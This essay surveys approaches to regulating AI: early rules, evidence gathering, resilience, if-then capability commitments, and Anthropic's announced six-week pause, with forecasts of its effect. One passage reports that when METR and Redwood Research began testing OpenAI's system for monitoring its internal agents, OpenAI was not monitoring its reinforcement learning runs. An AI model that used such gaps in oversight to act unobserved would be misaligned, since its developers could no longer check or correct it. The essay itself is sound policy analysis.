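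Kolt and colleagues give one of the best arguments for regulating AI before its harms are proven. The case for regulation can weaken as evidence accumulates, though people usually assume it grows. Closing a border works best when a disease has infected only a few travellers, which is also when doctors know little about it. A year later they know much more, but the disease is everywhere and closing the border achieves little. Regulating AI may also work best early if its harms spread quickly through connected systems.

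To regulate AI early, governments have to know what to restrict. Europe's drafters acted early and wrote rules for the wrong kind of AI. Early rules can also punish harmless behaviour. Chesterman points to America's 1984 computer crime law, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse. And companies may shape the rules for their own benefit. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist George Stigler's argument that large firms have more reason to influence regulators than the scattered public does.

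Others would gather evidence before regulating. Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that governments should encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards and protect independent researchers. These measures are useful whether or not the worst fears are justified, and they make later rules more accurate.

But the companies hold most of the evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding strong proof favours companies that benefit when proof is lacking, as tobacco companies did. Leaded petrol had the same problem for forty years. Even a willing company can miss evidence. METR reported in October 2026 that when it and Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. OpenAI has since begun to monitor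 the runs of its most capable models.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for resilience. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They therefore think governments should strengthen society's defences, such as computer security, and avoid restricting powerful models to a few companies. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and that one leak could defeat them.

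A recent emergency, in which AI helped defenders as well as attackers, partly supports them. In October 2026 researchers who had used AI to search for security flaws found two critical ones in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites. But fixes came quickly, and nobody had reported mass attacks by 26 October.

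Resilience works less well when the defence takes much longer than the attack. Engineers can repair software in days, but a vaccine for a new disease takes months to make and distribute. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses also doesn't slow a small group that wants to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about most of the economy but wrong about the rare cases that matter most.

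A fourth approach is to agree now on what to do if a specified danger appears. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives this example: if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must ensure that users cannot easily get that help. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the response. If it never arrives, the commitment places little burden on the developer. Several leading companies have adopted policies of this kind.

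Safety commitments triggered by a model's capabilities depend on tests that may miss the danger, and on companies that can change their minds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because it thought stopping alone would do little good while rivals continued. Reaching a trigger may also lead to less action than people expect. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its highest level of danger, yet both are available with safeguards.

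Laws could make such commitments harder to abandon, but someone would have to define what triggers them. Kolt and colleagues observe that the EU's law does not specify what evidence would justify adding a use of AI to the high-risk list. They do not think this is necessarily a flaw, because very detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. Making a trigger more precise would make it harder to ignore but easier to design around.

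These approaches suit different parts of the problem. Disclosure rules impose little burden and are easy to revise, so there is little reason to delay them. Better computer security is worth having under any forecast. Publishing the weights of a very capable model cannot be undone, so the model needs a safety test first, even an imperfect one. The hardest dispute to settle is whether to stop developing models whose dangers nobody can yet measure.

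### A pause of at least six weeks

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

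Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

A six-week pause by one company may delay a dangerous capability by only a few days. Suppose one company would develop the capability on 1 June and its rival on 4 June. If only the first company pauses, the capability arrives on 4 June, three days later than it otherwise would. If both pause, it arrives in mid-July. The forecasters' model is more complicated, but competition limits the delay from any pause that only one company observes.

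The pause could still be useful despite the estimate. Its stated purpose was to make Anthropic's own next model safer, and six weeks of security work could help with that even if the rest of the industry carried on. The work might prevent a theft of the model's weights, which nobody could reverse. The main argument against pausing is that a careful company may fall behind a less careful one, but the loss from six weeks is probably small.

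Longer pauses would need rivals to agree. Vermeer thought a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks, and noted that even many signatories of the 2023 letter asking for one ignored it. Vermeer thought a serious incident might change this. The break-ins of 2026 have led to lawsuits and a delay by one company, but not to a joint halt like the one biologists observed in 1974, before their field had much commercial competition.

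Governments would also have to check that everybody was complying with a pause. Large training runs need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could monitor much more easily than copies of a finished model. Small experiments would be harder to detect, and could produce better training methods that companies would use as soon as the pause ended.
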